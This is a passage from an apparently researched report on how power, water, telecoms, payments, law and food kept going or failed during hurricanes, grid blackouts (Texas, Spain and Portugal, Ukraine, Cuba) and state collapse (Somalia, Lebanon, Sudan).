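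Emigration explains part of the gap between the two studies of registered deaths. Many people left Puerto Rico after Maria, so fewer deaths would be expected in a normal autumn among the smaller population that stayed. Ignoring this underestimates the excess deaths. The university study also covered more months. Its estimate, which the government adopted as the official toll, is the best supported of the three, although it depends on uncertain figures for how many people left.

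Respondents in the household survey attributed about a third of these deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The university study found the risk of death was highest for older men and people in the poorest municipalities, where it also lasted longest.

### Local water, solar power and kitchens

More than 200 small water systems in Puerto Rico, mostly in the mountains, operated outside the public water authority and served a few percent of the population. Their independence helped those where water ran downhill from a spring, because neighbors could clear the intake and mend the pipe without waiting for the grid. Systems that pumped from wells stopped unless someone found a generator and fuel. Many of the small systems had struggled to disinfect their water even before Maria, so the water they supplied after the storm was not always safe.

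In the mountain town of Adjuntas, the community organization Casa Pueblo had used solar panels since 1999. Its building still had power after Maria, and people came to charge phones and run medical equipment. Casa Pueblo also handed out thousands of solar lamps. But the wind wrecked much of a large solar farm in Humacao, and many rooftop systems without batteries shut down with the grid, a safety feature that protects repair crews.

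Volunteers opened a mutual-aid center in Caguas, which began as a community kitchen, and others followed in other towns. Volunteers cooked meals, cleared roads and ran clinics, often with donations from Puerto Ricans on the mainland. Most of the centers were emergent groups, although some grew out of older political or neighborhood organizations. They began work quickly and knew who lived nearby.

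These efforts were small for an island of more than three million people. A charging station helped those who could travel to it, and a kitchen could miss a bedridden person on an uncleared road. Towns without an active organization or relatives abroad had less to start with. Nobody has fully counted the people the local groups failed to reach, and accounts by organizers and supporters tend to describe the places where something worked. The high death rates in poor municipalities suggest that the gaps were large.

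Since then Puerto Rico has handed most of PREPA's work to private companies. LUMA Energy took over transmission and distribution in 2021, and Genera PR took over the power plants in 2023. Hurricane Fiona blacked out the island in September 2022, and equipment failures blacked out nearly all of it on December 31, 2024, and again in April 2025. Private management has not been enough to make the service reliable, though the companies inherited a badly damaged system.

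More than 100,000 households have installed rooftop solar, usually with batteries, rather than wait for the grid to improve. In 2023 Casa Pueblo and its partners opened a small shared grid for businesses in the center of Adjuntas. Households that rent or can't afford panels still depend on the main grid. In 2025 the US Department of Energy redirected $365 million to grid repairs from a program for solar panels and batteries at health centers and subsidized housing.

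## Electricity blackouts: which services continued

Puerto Rico's outage lasted months because Hurricane Maria had wrecked the lines. Most large blackouts involve far less damage to equipment, so their length depends mainly on how fast operators can restart the grid. Until then, hospitals, pumping stations and phone masts can use only the energy they have stored.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and controls before its generator turns, and it normally takes that power from the grid. After a total collapse, operators can import power from a neighboring grid that is still running. Otherwise they need a black-start plant, which can start without outside power. Hydroelectric dams often serve as black-start plants because a battery or a small diesel engine is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbine.

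The black-start plant sends power along a chosen line to a larger plant, which can then start too. Together with some customers they form an island, a small grid that runs separately from everything else. Generators need customers to run steadily, but operators have to add them in small steps. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and until their controls respond the frequency falls by about

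f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S) hertz per second

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the extra demand and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. If f₀ is 50 hertz and H is 4 seconds, connecting a 10-megawatt (MW) neighborhood to an island with 100 MW of generators makes the frequency fall by 0.625 hertz per second. Protective equipment may start disconnecting parts of the island within a few seconds. On a 25,000 MW grid, the same neighborhood would make the frequency fall by only 0.0025 hertz per second.

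Operators then join the islands, a step called synchronization. The voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current have to match on both sides before they close the switch. If one island runs at 50 hertz and another at 50.05, their waves line up only once every 20 seconds, and closing the switch at the wrong moment can damage generators.

Restarting a grid needs one coordinator, because a town that reconnects its customers too early, even for a good local reason, can bring down the restarted section that other towns are waiting to join. The central operator decides which plants start first, which lines carry the power and how much demand each area may add. Vincent Ostrom accepted that a polycentric system could have monocentric parts, and this central control is an example, although the restart still depends on local crews, such as those at a hydroelectric dam.

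The table lists five cases, roughly in order of how long people had to cope.

| Blackout | Length | Deaths | Services that largely continued | Services that stopped or shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 1 to 6 hours | None reported | Switching by hand at substations | Remote control, a utility call center |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Up to 16 hours | At least eight in Spain | Emergency and intensive care, radio, cash sales | Trains, traffic lights, many card payments and mobile connections |
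| Cuba, July 2026 | About two days for one of three collapses | No reliable count | Buildings with fuel, batteries or solar panels | Most water pumping and refrigeration |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to four days | 246 by the state's count | Emergency care, many grocery stores | Home heating, tap water, part of the gas supply |
| Ukraine since October 2022 | Hours at a time, over years | No separate count | Hospitals, trains, many bank branches | Heating, elevators, industry |

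### Texas, February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only weak links to the rest of the country. When Winter Storm Uri brought days of freezing weather in February 2021, power plants failed across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out for over two days. That was nearly half the state's record winter demand.

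Early on February 15 the frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, relays would have begun disconnecting more generators, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed. ERCOT prevented this by ordering local utilities to cut off customers, up to 20,000 MW of demand at once.

ERCOT's chief executive said afterward that a full collapse could have lasted weeks or longer. More than half of the state's black-start units had trouble at some point during the storm because of the same cold and fuel shortages that stopped other plants. According to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze*, the federal report recommended research on whether these units would be available in such weather.

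Power cuts were much shorter in neighboring grids. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports nearly three days of cuts in ERCOT's area, about five hours in the grid to the north, and just over two hours in the grid to the east. Those two grids could import large amounts of power from milder regions, while ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW. El Paso, which belongs to the western US grid, lost very little power. Its utility had also protected its plants against cold after a freeze in 2011, so the city's experience can't show how much its links to other grids helped.

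The gas and electricity shortages made each other worse. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the cold affected more than 1,000 generating units, and that 57% of them burned gas and mainly struggled to get fuel. Some wells and processing plants had frozen. Utilities cut power to others because their owners had never registered them as critical, which left power plants with even less gas.

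ERCOT set the total amount of power to cut, and local utilities chose which neighborhoods would lose it. The utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but after sparing the circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites, they had few left to rotate. Some Texans went without power for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, while people a few streets away never lost it.

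Hospitals had generators, but many ran short of water. One hospital in Austin lost water pressure, which shut off its heating, and had to move some patients. More than 14 million people had trouble with their water because treatment plants lost power, pipes burst, and residents left taps dripping to keep their pipes from freezing. Utilities told people to boil their water, but many had no way to heat it.

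H-E-B, a Texas grocery chain with its own emergency planners, kept many stores open for shorter hours and limited what each customer could buy. When the power failed at its Leander store, staff let the people in line take their groceries without paying. A Houston furniture dealer opened his showrooms as shelters, and households with heat took in neighbors.

The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). Some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning after trying to keep warm with cars or grills, so improvised heating can be more dangerous than the outage.

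### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds at 12:33 p.m. on a mild spring day. Forty-nine experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated and found no single root cause, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association.

High voltage caused the blackout. Operators hold voltage down partly by having power plants absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. As the voltage rose, plants disconnected to avoid damage and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports a loss of more than 2.5 gigawatts in roughly 78 seconds.

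Several safeguards against high voltage were weaker than they looked. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have, and some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Operators had other equipment that could lower the voltage, but only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. They had to switch in the rest by hand, which took longer than the collapse.

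Automatic systems then cut off customers as designed, which helps when a grid has too little power. Engineers had not designed these systems to stop a collapse that began with high voltage. The investigators' simulations suggest that more heavy spinning generators would not have kept the grids of Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco and added black-start plants later, while Portugal started with black-start plants and later drew on power from Spain, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). A PAC World timeline shows the first line from France live again at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse. Portugal called on its two black-start plants at 12:35 and 12:43 p.m., but their first attempts failed. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that they succeeded at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m.,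 and that a line from Spain sped up the restoration from 6:36 p.m. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

Several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, tried to start their own electrical islands, failed, and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. According to Power Magazine, they failed partly because black-start units were hard to start and solar plants that nobody could control destabilized the small islands. The national operators' phone systems worked, but those at local distribution companies and power plants failed, so the people carrying out the restart could be hard to reach. If France had also lost power, Spain would have depended on the same kind of black-start plants that failed that afternoon. The investigators want realistic black-start tests every three years.

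**Hospitals.** Most hospitals in both countries kept emergency and intensive care going on generators. In Portugal, many canceled planned surgery and went back to paper records. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large Lisbon maternity hospital was down to one hour of generator power. Officials took nearly five hours to find out how much fuel the country's hospitals had, and fuel trucks needed police escorts through the traffic. Some clinics had no generator, and staff in the north moved vaccines to a supermarket's refrigerators. Several of the paper's authors helped run the response, so they saw these problems directly but were also judging their colleagues' work.

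Ambulance services were less prepared. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackout in Spain* that no ambulance service in the country had a plan for a blackout. Some had older radios that could have replaced the failing phone networks, but their staff often didn't know how to use them.

Portugal's four mobile operators lost grid power at the same moment, which makes them the best natural comparison in this case study. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) used signals from a large sample of phones to measure how many customers had no service at all.

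| Operator | Customers without service at the worst point | Kehoe's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% | Large batteries at many sites |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | Fairly large reserves at its own sites |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Uneven reserves, which ran out in stages |
| DIGI | More than 90% | Small batteries, and probably a failure at the core of the network |

All four networks saved power by switching off 5G, so their results differed mostly because of the batteries and generators they had already installed. Portuguese base-station batteries last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. DIGI was also the newest network, and most of its sites were on city rooftops with little room for batteries.

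**Payments.** Banco de España (2025) found that the number of card transactions and cash withdrawals in Spain fell by about 55% during the blackout compared with a similar day. People could still pay with cash, but most cash machines need electricity and a connection. Online spending also fell in parts of Spain that never lost power, such as the Canary Islands. CaixaBank Research suggests this was because the servers were on the mainland.

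**Radio and transport.** Radio worked better than other ways of reaching the public. Stations have generators and relay sites have their own power, according to Mercado Negro's *La radio el medio que nunca falla*, and listeners used car radios and battery-powered sets. CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025), an official survey, found that 89.2% of people gave a very positive rating to the information from the stations they heard. Electric trains stopped between stations, and rescuers in Spain helped tens of thousands of passengers. Portuguese air traffic control stayed fully operational, according to Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*, but airlines canceled many flights at Lisbon.

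*2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a Wikipedia article, counts at least seven deaths in Spain, including three members of one family who were probably poisoned by carbon monoxide from a generator. It leaves out a woman who died when her home ventilator stopped, a case Castro-Delgado and colleagues include. These deaths were each attributed individually to the blackout, as deaths were to Hurricane Maria in its first official toll, so the true number may be higher.

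### Ukraine, from a cyberattack to years of bombardment

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. The attackers also erased software on control computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to substations, and flooded a call center with calls so that customers could not report outages.

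Crews from the Ukrainian distributors drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. Of these cases, this one most resembles a failure of control software, because the lines and transformers were intact. The manual fallback worked because the equipment still had hand controls and the staff knew how to use them. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many US utilities had no such fallback. The Ukrainian distributors needed manual control long after power returned, because their control centers were still not fully working more than two months later.

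Ukraine disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned test hours before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, and it never reconnected. Its grid ran in isolation for three weeks, then joined the continental European grid about a year ahead of schedule. The connection later allowed Ukraine to import up to 2,100 MW from its neighbors.

Russia began large-scale missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. On November 23 the strikes disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control and blacked out most of the country. Operators restored power in stages over the following day or so, starting with critical services. By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost well over half of its prewar generating capacity to destruction or occupation.

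The national operator, Ukrenergo, limits how much electricity each region may use. Regional companies rotate the cuts among groups of customers, which Texas utilities could not manage, and publish timetables so that a bakery or a family can plan around the cuts.

Repairs in Ukraine depend on local crews, who work at sites Russia may strike again. More than 100 energy workers have died since the invasion. Crews need large transformers, which can take a year or more to build. Much of Ukraine's high-voltage network runs at 330 or 750 kilovolts, which few European Union countries use, so donors had few spares that fitted. Donors sent what they could, including parts from closed power plants, and paid for much of the rest.

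Cities and other organizations set up backups for grid power. Local authorities opened thousands of "points of invincibility", heated rooms and tents where people could charge phones and get online. More than 1,000 bank branches agreed to stay open on generators with backup communications. The railway had diesel locomotives to fall back on, unlike Spain's electric trains in 2025. Households and firms imported hundreds of thousands of small generators.

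Heating was the hardest service for these substitutes to replace. Many apartment buildings in Kyiv get their heat from a few large plants. In January 2026, strikes during a hard frost left about 6,000 buildings without heat, and the mayor urged residents to leave the city temporarily if they could. A courtyard generator can charge phones but can't heat a tower block. Power links with neighboring countries also carry risks. At the end of that month, faults on two high-voltage lines stopped Kyiv's metro and blacked out much of Moldova.

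Nobody reported deaths from the 2015 attack. Deaths caused by power cuts during the war are hard to separate from those caused by the strikes and the cold.

### Cuba, where the backups ran out of fuel

Cuba had more local generation than almost any country of its size. After a series of blackouts, the government installed more than 1,000 small diesel and fuel-oil plants in 2005 and 2006, and outages became rare for some years. The plants were geographically dispersed, as polycentric theorists favor, but they all needed fuel that the state bought abroad with scarce foreign currency.

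Cuba's grid collapsed completely in October 2024, when the country's largest power plant failed, and has done so repeatedly since. In January 2026 the United States cut off Cuba's oil supplies. Cuban authorities said they lacked fuel for the generators that support the aging grid, according to The Straits Times' *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026). El Punto Crítico's *Registra Cuba colapso del sistema eléctrico nacional* (2026) counted six general blackouts in the year to August 3. The Express Tribune's *Cuba power grid suffers nationwide collapse* (2026) reported another collapse in September. The Cuban government blames the United States, which in turn blames economic mismanagement. Both explanations can be true, since the grid was already failing before the oil cutoff.

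Cuban operators restart the grid by first building small "microsystems" that supply enough power to start the large thermal plants, Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) explains. After the July 10 collapse, they reconnected the whole country in two days, according to Torres's *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout* (2026). The grid failed again on July 14. The Straits Times' *Cuba's power grid collapses again during restoration efforts after nationwide blackout* (2026) reported that on August 3 the grid collapsed while operators were still restoring it from a blackout the night before. Cuba has no line to a neighboring grid, so operators have to restore power from their own plants each time.

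### How the length of an outage changes what people need

For the first few hours of a blackout, services depend on batteries. Phone masts with two-hour and eight-hour batteries both keep working through a one-hour outage, which may be why nobody notices the difference until a longer one.

By the end of the first day, fuel becomes the main concern. The Lisbon maternity hospital needed a delivery from a tanker, which had to get through on roads without working traffic lights. After several days, water and heat may matter more than electricity itself, as they did in Texas hospitals. Over months, organizations need money, spare parts and people who can do repairs. Ukraine and Cuba both lost much of their generating capacity, but Ukraine had donors, neighbors with working grids, and land borders through which it could bring in equipment. Some Lebanese neighborhoods have relied on private generators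 for years, though many households could not afford them.

The number of deaths in a blackout depends on the weather as well as on how long the power is out. Most of the Texans who died were killed by cold, whereas the blackout in Spain and Portugal came on a mild April day. A 16-hour outage there during a January frost might have killed many more people.

### Which services were really independent

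The services that kept going usually had stored energy on site and staff who could act without waiting for permission. Hospitals with full fuel tanks, radio stations, MEO's better-equipped masts and the Ukrainian substation crews fit this description. Staff also needed practice, which the ambulance crews with unfamiliar radios lacked.

Some systems that seemed independent still depended on others. Texas gas producers needed electricity from the power plants they supplied. Shops in the Canary Islands had power but relied on servers in mainland Spain. Rooftop solar panels in Spain disconnected when the grid's voltage rose. Cuba's small power plants were in different towns but shared one fuel supply. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis with charged batteries stopped at dark traffic lights.

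An organization can find out whether its backups depend on an outside supply by switching that supply off for a day. An inventory can miss this dependence, and would have listed Cuba's generators and the ambulance crews' old radios as working.

### What central and local bodies did well

Central operators did best at tasks where one mistake could affect everyone. ERCOT kept its grid from collapsing, the Spanish and Portuguese operators restored theirs in less than a day, and Ukrenergo divided a shortage among regions. None of this would have worked if each city had decided for itself how much power to take.

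Central bodies did worse at knowing local conditions and informing the public. Portugal's civil protection authority sent its first text-message alert at 6 p.m., and it reached fewer than half of the intended recipients. By then, 23 municipalities had been using their own emergency plans for more than three hours. The cabinet did not declare an energy crisis until 8:30 p.m., when power was already returning in places. The government wanted hospitals to get power back first, but Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues found that some areas without critical sites got it back sooner. Power has to be restored from working plants along working lines, so a hospital at the far end of the network still needs a full tank of generator fuel.

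Local bodies were better at deciding which patients to move, which rooms to heat and whose refrigerator could take the vaccines. They did badly when their decisions shifted work onto others. Several hospital groups in central Portugal turned off their scanners to save power without coordinating with their neighbors, and Coimbra's hospitals had to take their stroke patients. This saved fuel at each of those hospitals but would have been disastrous if Coimbra had turned off its scanners too.

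## State collapse: who provided power, money, law and food

In the hurricanes and blackouts described so far, some higher authority survived and eventually sent crews, money or orders. When a state collapses, there may be no one to send them. People then have to get power, money, law and food without the state for years, so stopgaps have to become lasting arrangements.

Somalia had no functioning central government for two decades after 1991. Lebanon still had a government after its banks and currency collapsed in 2019, but its national electricity utility could supply only a few hours of power a day. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have fought each other since April 2023. Ukraine's wartime municipalities were better placed because they had support from a national government, a grid operator and foreign donors.

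### Somalia after 1991

Mohamed Siad Barre's dictatorship in Somalia fell in January 1991. Militias fought over what was left, and a famine killed 240,000 people, according to Menkhaus's *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* (2012). A UN force withdrew in 1995 without restoring a government. By then, people in many neighborhoods, towns and villages had made their own arrangements for security and trade.

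Money from abroad reached Somalis through transfer companies known as hawilaad. A Somali in Minneapolis who wanted to send $200 to his mother in Mogadishu paid a local agent, who sent her details to an office near her. That office paid her from its own cash, and the two offices settled up later, often through traders who imported goods. The companies needed no Somali bank or court, because agents who stole would disgrace relatives whom everyone in the business knew. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) cites an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion a year sent this way.

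These companies still depended on governments abroad. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of Al-Barakaat, the largest of them, on suspicion that it financed terrorism. Al-Barakaat closed and its depositors lost access to their money, though rivals took over much of its business.

Telephone companies grew quickly because the state monopoly had gone. Telecom Somalia opened in 1994, while people were still fighting in Mogadishu. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, 2008) reports that companies could install a landline in three days, while customers in neighboring Kenya waited for years. A line cost $10 a month, with free local calls. But there was no regulator to make rival networks connect, and for years they often did not, so some businesses kept a phone from each company.

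Most Somalis relied on xeer, a customary law older than colonial rule, to settle disputes. Powell and colleagues explain that every Somali is born into a group of relatives who share a great-grandfather and must pay compensation if one of them harms an outsider. Elders from both clans hear the case, and if they cannot agree, they appoint an elder from a third clan. A thief usually returns two animals for each one stolen. A killer's relatives typically pay 100 camels for a man and 50 for a woman. Because the whole group pays, relatives have a reason to restrain a troublemaker, and they can disown one who repeatedly makes them pay compensation.

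Under xeer, Somali customary law, hearings are cheap and users enforce their own rules, both of which fit Elinor Ostrom's design principles. It works much less well for people whose clan is too weak to demand compensation. The Bantu farmers of the southern rivers, whom many Somalis looked down on, lost land under Barre and then property to the warlords who replaced him.

Businesses paid for much of the security in Mogadishu. MERIP's *There and Back Again in Somalia* (2007) describes a capital that by the late 1990s was divided among warlords, neighborhood watch groups, private guards and local sharia courts. Businessmen financed the courts, and clan elders oversaw them. Menkhaus stresses that elders could not have restored order alone. They worked with clerics, market women who shamed militiamen, and merchants who could offer gunmen salaried jobs. In some towns, committees of elders set what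 generator owners could charge for electricity, but other arrangements were little more than protection rackets.

Somalis also kept using the old shilling notes without a central bank. Leeson calculates that the shilling lost value against the dollar at nearly 120% a year in Barre's last four years and about 6% a year from 1991 to 2000. The notes held their value because few people could print more. Their value fell sharply after a warlord imported new ones to pay for his faction, and again when supporters of a would-be government did the same.

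### Were Somalis better off without a state?

Leeson compared 18 indicators from Barre's last years with their values for 2000 to 2005. Fourteen improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Recorded income per person fell, but Leeson argued that managers under Barre had inflated the earlier figure. Powell and colleagues ranked Somalia against 41 other sub-Saharan countries, although some had no figures for 1990. The table combines some of their results, and a rank of 1 is best.

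| Indicator | Leeson, 1985–1990 | Leeson, 2000–2005 | Powell and colleagues, rank in 1990 | Rank in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years | 37 | 18 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 | 32 | 38 |
| Young children immunized against measles | 30% | 40% | 38 | 42 |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 | 29 | 8 |
| People with access to clean water | 29% | 29% | No data | 41 |
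| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% | Not ranked | Not ranked |

The two studies contradict each other on infant deaths. Leeson reports a fall of 24%, but his two figures come from different agencies. Powell and colleagues used World Bank data, which show 133 deaths per 1,000 births in 2005 and no improvement since 1990. Somalia had no statistical office, so neither result is reliable. Leeson also reports that the share of babies with low birth weight dropped from 16% to 0.3%. The second figure is several times lower than in the healthiest countries and is almost certainly an error. Excluding low birth weight, 13 of Leeson's 17 other indicators improved.

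Barre's last years were also a low baseline for comparison. Civil war had begun in the north in 1988, and the government was spending less than 1% of national income on economic and social services. In Powell and colleagues' data, life expectancy fell by two years between 1985 and 1990 and then rose by five, so the gain from 1985 is only three years in two decades. Leeson's comparison also leaves out 1991 and 1992, when famine and war killed the most people.

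Some of Somalia's rise in rank came from other countries' losses, because HIV lowered life expectancy in much of eastern and southern Africa during the 1990s but spread far less in Somalia. Powell and colleagues also compared Somalia with five African countries that had wars at about the same time, a comparison less affected by this problem. Somalia improved more on five of seven measures, including life expectancy, but did worse on infant deaths and tuberculosis.

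Foreign money also complicates the comparison. Aid fell from 58% of national income in the mid-1980s to 9%, and because donors had paid for nearly all education, its loss probably explains much of the decline in schooling. Remittances grew as Somalis fled abroad. Leeson accepts that remittances mattered but argues that the collapse made them easier to send, since Barre's government had banned an earlier transfer system. Even so, a family in Mogadishu that lives on wages earned in Minneapolis depends on a working state abroad.

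National averages also include Somaliland, the northern region that declared independence in 1991 and built its own parliament, courts and police. There, 45% of people had access to clean water, although maternal mortality was higher than in Somalia as a whole. Leeson treats Somaliland as nearly stateless because it raised little tax and relied on customary law, as do Powell and colleagues. Menkhaus considers it the most successful of the regional administrations. *State Failure, State-Building, and Prospects for a “Functional Failed State” in Somalia* also singles out municipalities as effective at providing security and basic services. On that reading, some of the good results came from places where Somalis had rebuilt government on a small scale.

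Both statistical studies stop in 2005. Ethiopian troops invaded Somalia in December 2006, and the Islamist group al-Shabab controlled most of the south by 2008. Assassins killed many civic leaders and drove others abroad. Businesses now taxed by al-Shabab, the transitional government or both were less willing to fund local authorities. Famine returned in 2011, while al-Shabab was keeping out much of the foreign food aid, and researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died. Leeson blames the renewed fighting on outsiders' attempts to impose a government. He may be right about the cause, but the elders and merchants could not stop an army.

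Local authorities in Somalia also could not issue recognized passports or borrow from international lenders (Menkhaus 2007, *Governance without Government in Somalia*). Some powerful people were content without a full state. The UK government's *Somalia case study* describes business allies of the political elite who wanted predictable security but not a state able to regulate and tax them.

Many Somalis lived better in the early 2000s than in the last years of a violent dictatorship, and private firms were particularly successful at providing telephone service and money transfers. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Leeson's paper suggests, and Leeson says that a limited, lawful government might have done even better.

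### Lebanon's three electricity suppliers

Lebanon's national utility, Électricité du Liban (EDL), was rationing power long before 2019, but the financial collapse left it short of dollars for fuel. EDL supplied seven to nine hours of power a day in February 2026, about four in July and sometimes two in August, according to Libnanews' *Liban : le courant d’État s’effondre, les générateurs flambent* (2026).

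Bazzi explains in *كهرباء «القوات»* that EDL was producing about 500 megawatts at most in August, to make its fuel last until the next ship came. With so little equipment running, a fault can more easily bring down the whole grid, and some districts miss their turn during the restart. Those districts could wait two days for power, and residents set up WhatsApp groups to tell one another when it came back. Bazzi attacks the party that runs the energy ministry, but the article's supply figures match those of Libnanews.

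EDL's finances leave it little room to recover. It expected to collect no more than $40 million a month against costs of over $100 million, according to Abboud in *كهرباء لبنان بالأرقام... عجز بـ190 مليون دولار والصيف مهدّد*. The state owed EDL more than $330 million. The National's *Lebanon cuts electricity to public institutions over unpaid bills* (2026) reports that the utility had begun to disconnect its public customers. It cannot easily disconnect the airport, which Bazzi says owes about $30 million, because flights depend on the power.

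Private operators fill most of the gap. They put diesel generators on vacant lots or in basements, string cables to nearby buildings and sell subscriptions. The energy ministry publishes an official price each month. In November 2026 it was 50,382 Lebanese pounds per kilowatt-hour in cities, according to Libnanews' *Liban : le tarif des générateurs privés baisse à 50 382 LL* (2026). That is about 56 US cents at the exchange rate of recent years, roughly twice EDL's average price.

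Électricité de Zahlé, a private company with a concession to distribute power in the eastern city of Zahlé, rented a generating plant and began supplying electricity around the clock in 2015.

| | National utility | Neighborhood generators | Zahlé's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of supply | Sometimes two a day in August 2026 | Many of the hours when EDL is off, for those who can pay | Nearly 24 a day from 2015, with rationing in the 2021 fuel shortage |
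| Price | 27 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in July 2026 | About 56 cents in November 2026, plus a fixed fee | Before 2019, one bill that was usually lower than the two bills paid elsewhere |
| Pollution | Fuel oil burned at a few large plants | Diesel exhaust beside homes | Diesel exhaust from one plant |
| Customers' choice | None | Often one operator per district | None, but under a public concession |

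Najat Saliba and colleagues at the American University of Beirut measured Beirut's air in 2023 and found that cancer-causing pollutants had doubled since 2017 in three areas, which they blamed on generators. Human Rights Watch reported the same year that the poorest fifth of households with a generator subscription spent 88% of their income on it.

Many generator operators treat a district as their territory, and some have political protection, so a customer who complains may have nobody else to buy from. Local governments try to limit this power. In Sidon, a municipal committee requires operators to charge the official price and supply a minimum number of hours, according to Saida Online's *لجنة تنظيم قطاع المولدات في بلدية صيدا تصدر بيان تكلفة الاشتراكات الكهربائية* (2026). But inspectors have limited leverage when disconnecting an operator would cut power to the whole street.

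Zahlé's electricity company could replace the generators because it already had poles, meters and customers who paid their bills. Generator owners fought back, and the company reported gunfire at its equipment. The company's success also depended partly on cheap, subsidized power from EDL, the national utility. Blending that power with its own expensive electricity kept bills low, and the company had to burn more diesel for every extra hour without EDL's supply.

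All three suppliers need imported fuel. When war raised oil prices in 2026, EDL could afford less fuel, and more of its customers turned to the generators just as these became more expensive. Libnanews' *Liban : l’électricité rallume la colère sociale* (2026) reported in September that the official generator price had risen by nearly 60%. Although the generators protect people well against a broken power line, they offer poor protection against a fuel shock. Households that could afford solar panels and batteries were better protected.

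### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

When fighting reached Khartoum in April 2023, officials fled and most international aid agencies withdrew their staff. Residents set up Emergency Response Rooms, neighborhood groups that run kitchens and clinics, repair water systems and help people escape. The groups were new, but many members already knew one another from the committees that had organized protests against the government since 2018. The movement has more than 20,000 volunteers in 13 states, according to an analysis by the researcher Musab Alshafie Mohamed in allAfrica's *Sudan: Who Speaks for Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms?* (2026).

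Volunteers in a room usually start with what neighbors say they need. They draw up a short budget, such as one for a month of lentils, cooking oil and firewood, and send it to a council for their district or state. The council looks for money from charities, foreign governments and Sudanese abroad. Volunteers receive the money on their phones, buy from local traders, some of whom give credit, and send back receipts and photographs. The kitchen may be a few large pots in a courtyard. Clinics need more outside help. In southern Khartoum, volunteers and medical staff reopened Bashair hospital early in the war, and surgeons from Médecins Sans Frontières joined them.

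The rooms estimate that they have helped more than 11 million people. Nobody has checked this figure, and it probably counts some people more than once, since a family may use both a kitchen and a clinic. It also gives little indication of how long the help lasted. Almost 19.5 million people in Sudan face crisis levels of hunger or worse, according to the World Food Programme's *Sudan*.

This work is dangerous for volunteers. Mohamed puts the number killed at 140, and both sides have arrested volunteers whom they accused of helping the enemy. Professional aid workers face similar dangers. Siri (2026) reports in *Sudan's aid workers under fire as volunteers keep humanitarian lifeline alive* that 71 of them died in Sudan in 2025. But professionals usually have security rules and evacuation plans, which the volunteers lack.

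The rooms need phones as much as they need food. Banks closed and cash became scarce, so most of the rooms' money moves through Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's mobile app. When a communications blackout covered most of the country in February 2024, volunteers could not receive money, and many kitchens in Khartoum stopped cooking although their pots, traders and cooks were still there. Some rooms later used Starlink, a satellite service run by a single foreign company. Armed groups often control the terminals and charge for access.

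The communal kitchens' second shared weakness was their reliance on US funding. When the United States suspended foreign aid in early 2025, more than 1,100 of them closed, nearly 80% of the total. This was a common-cause failure, in which kitchens run by different volunteers in different neighborhoods closed because they lost the same funder.

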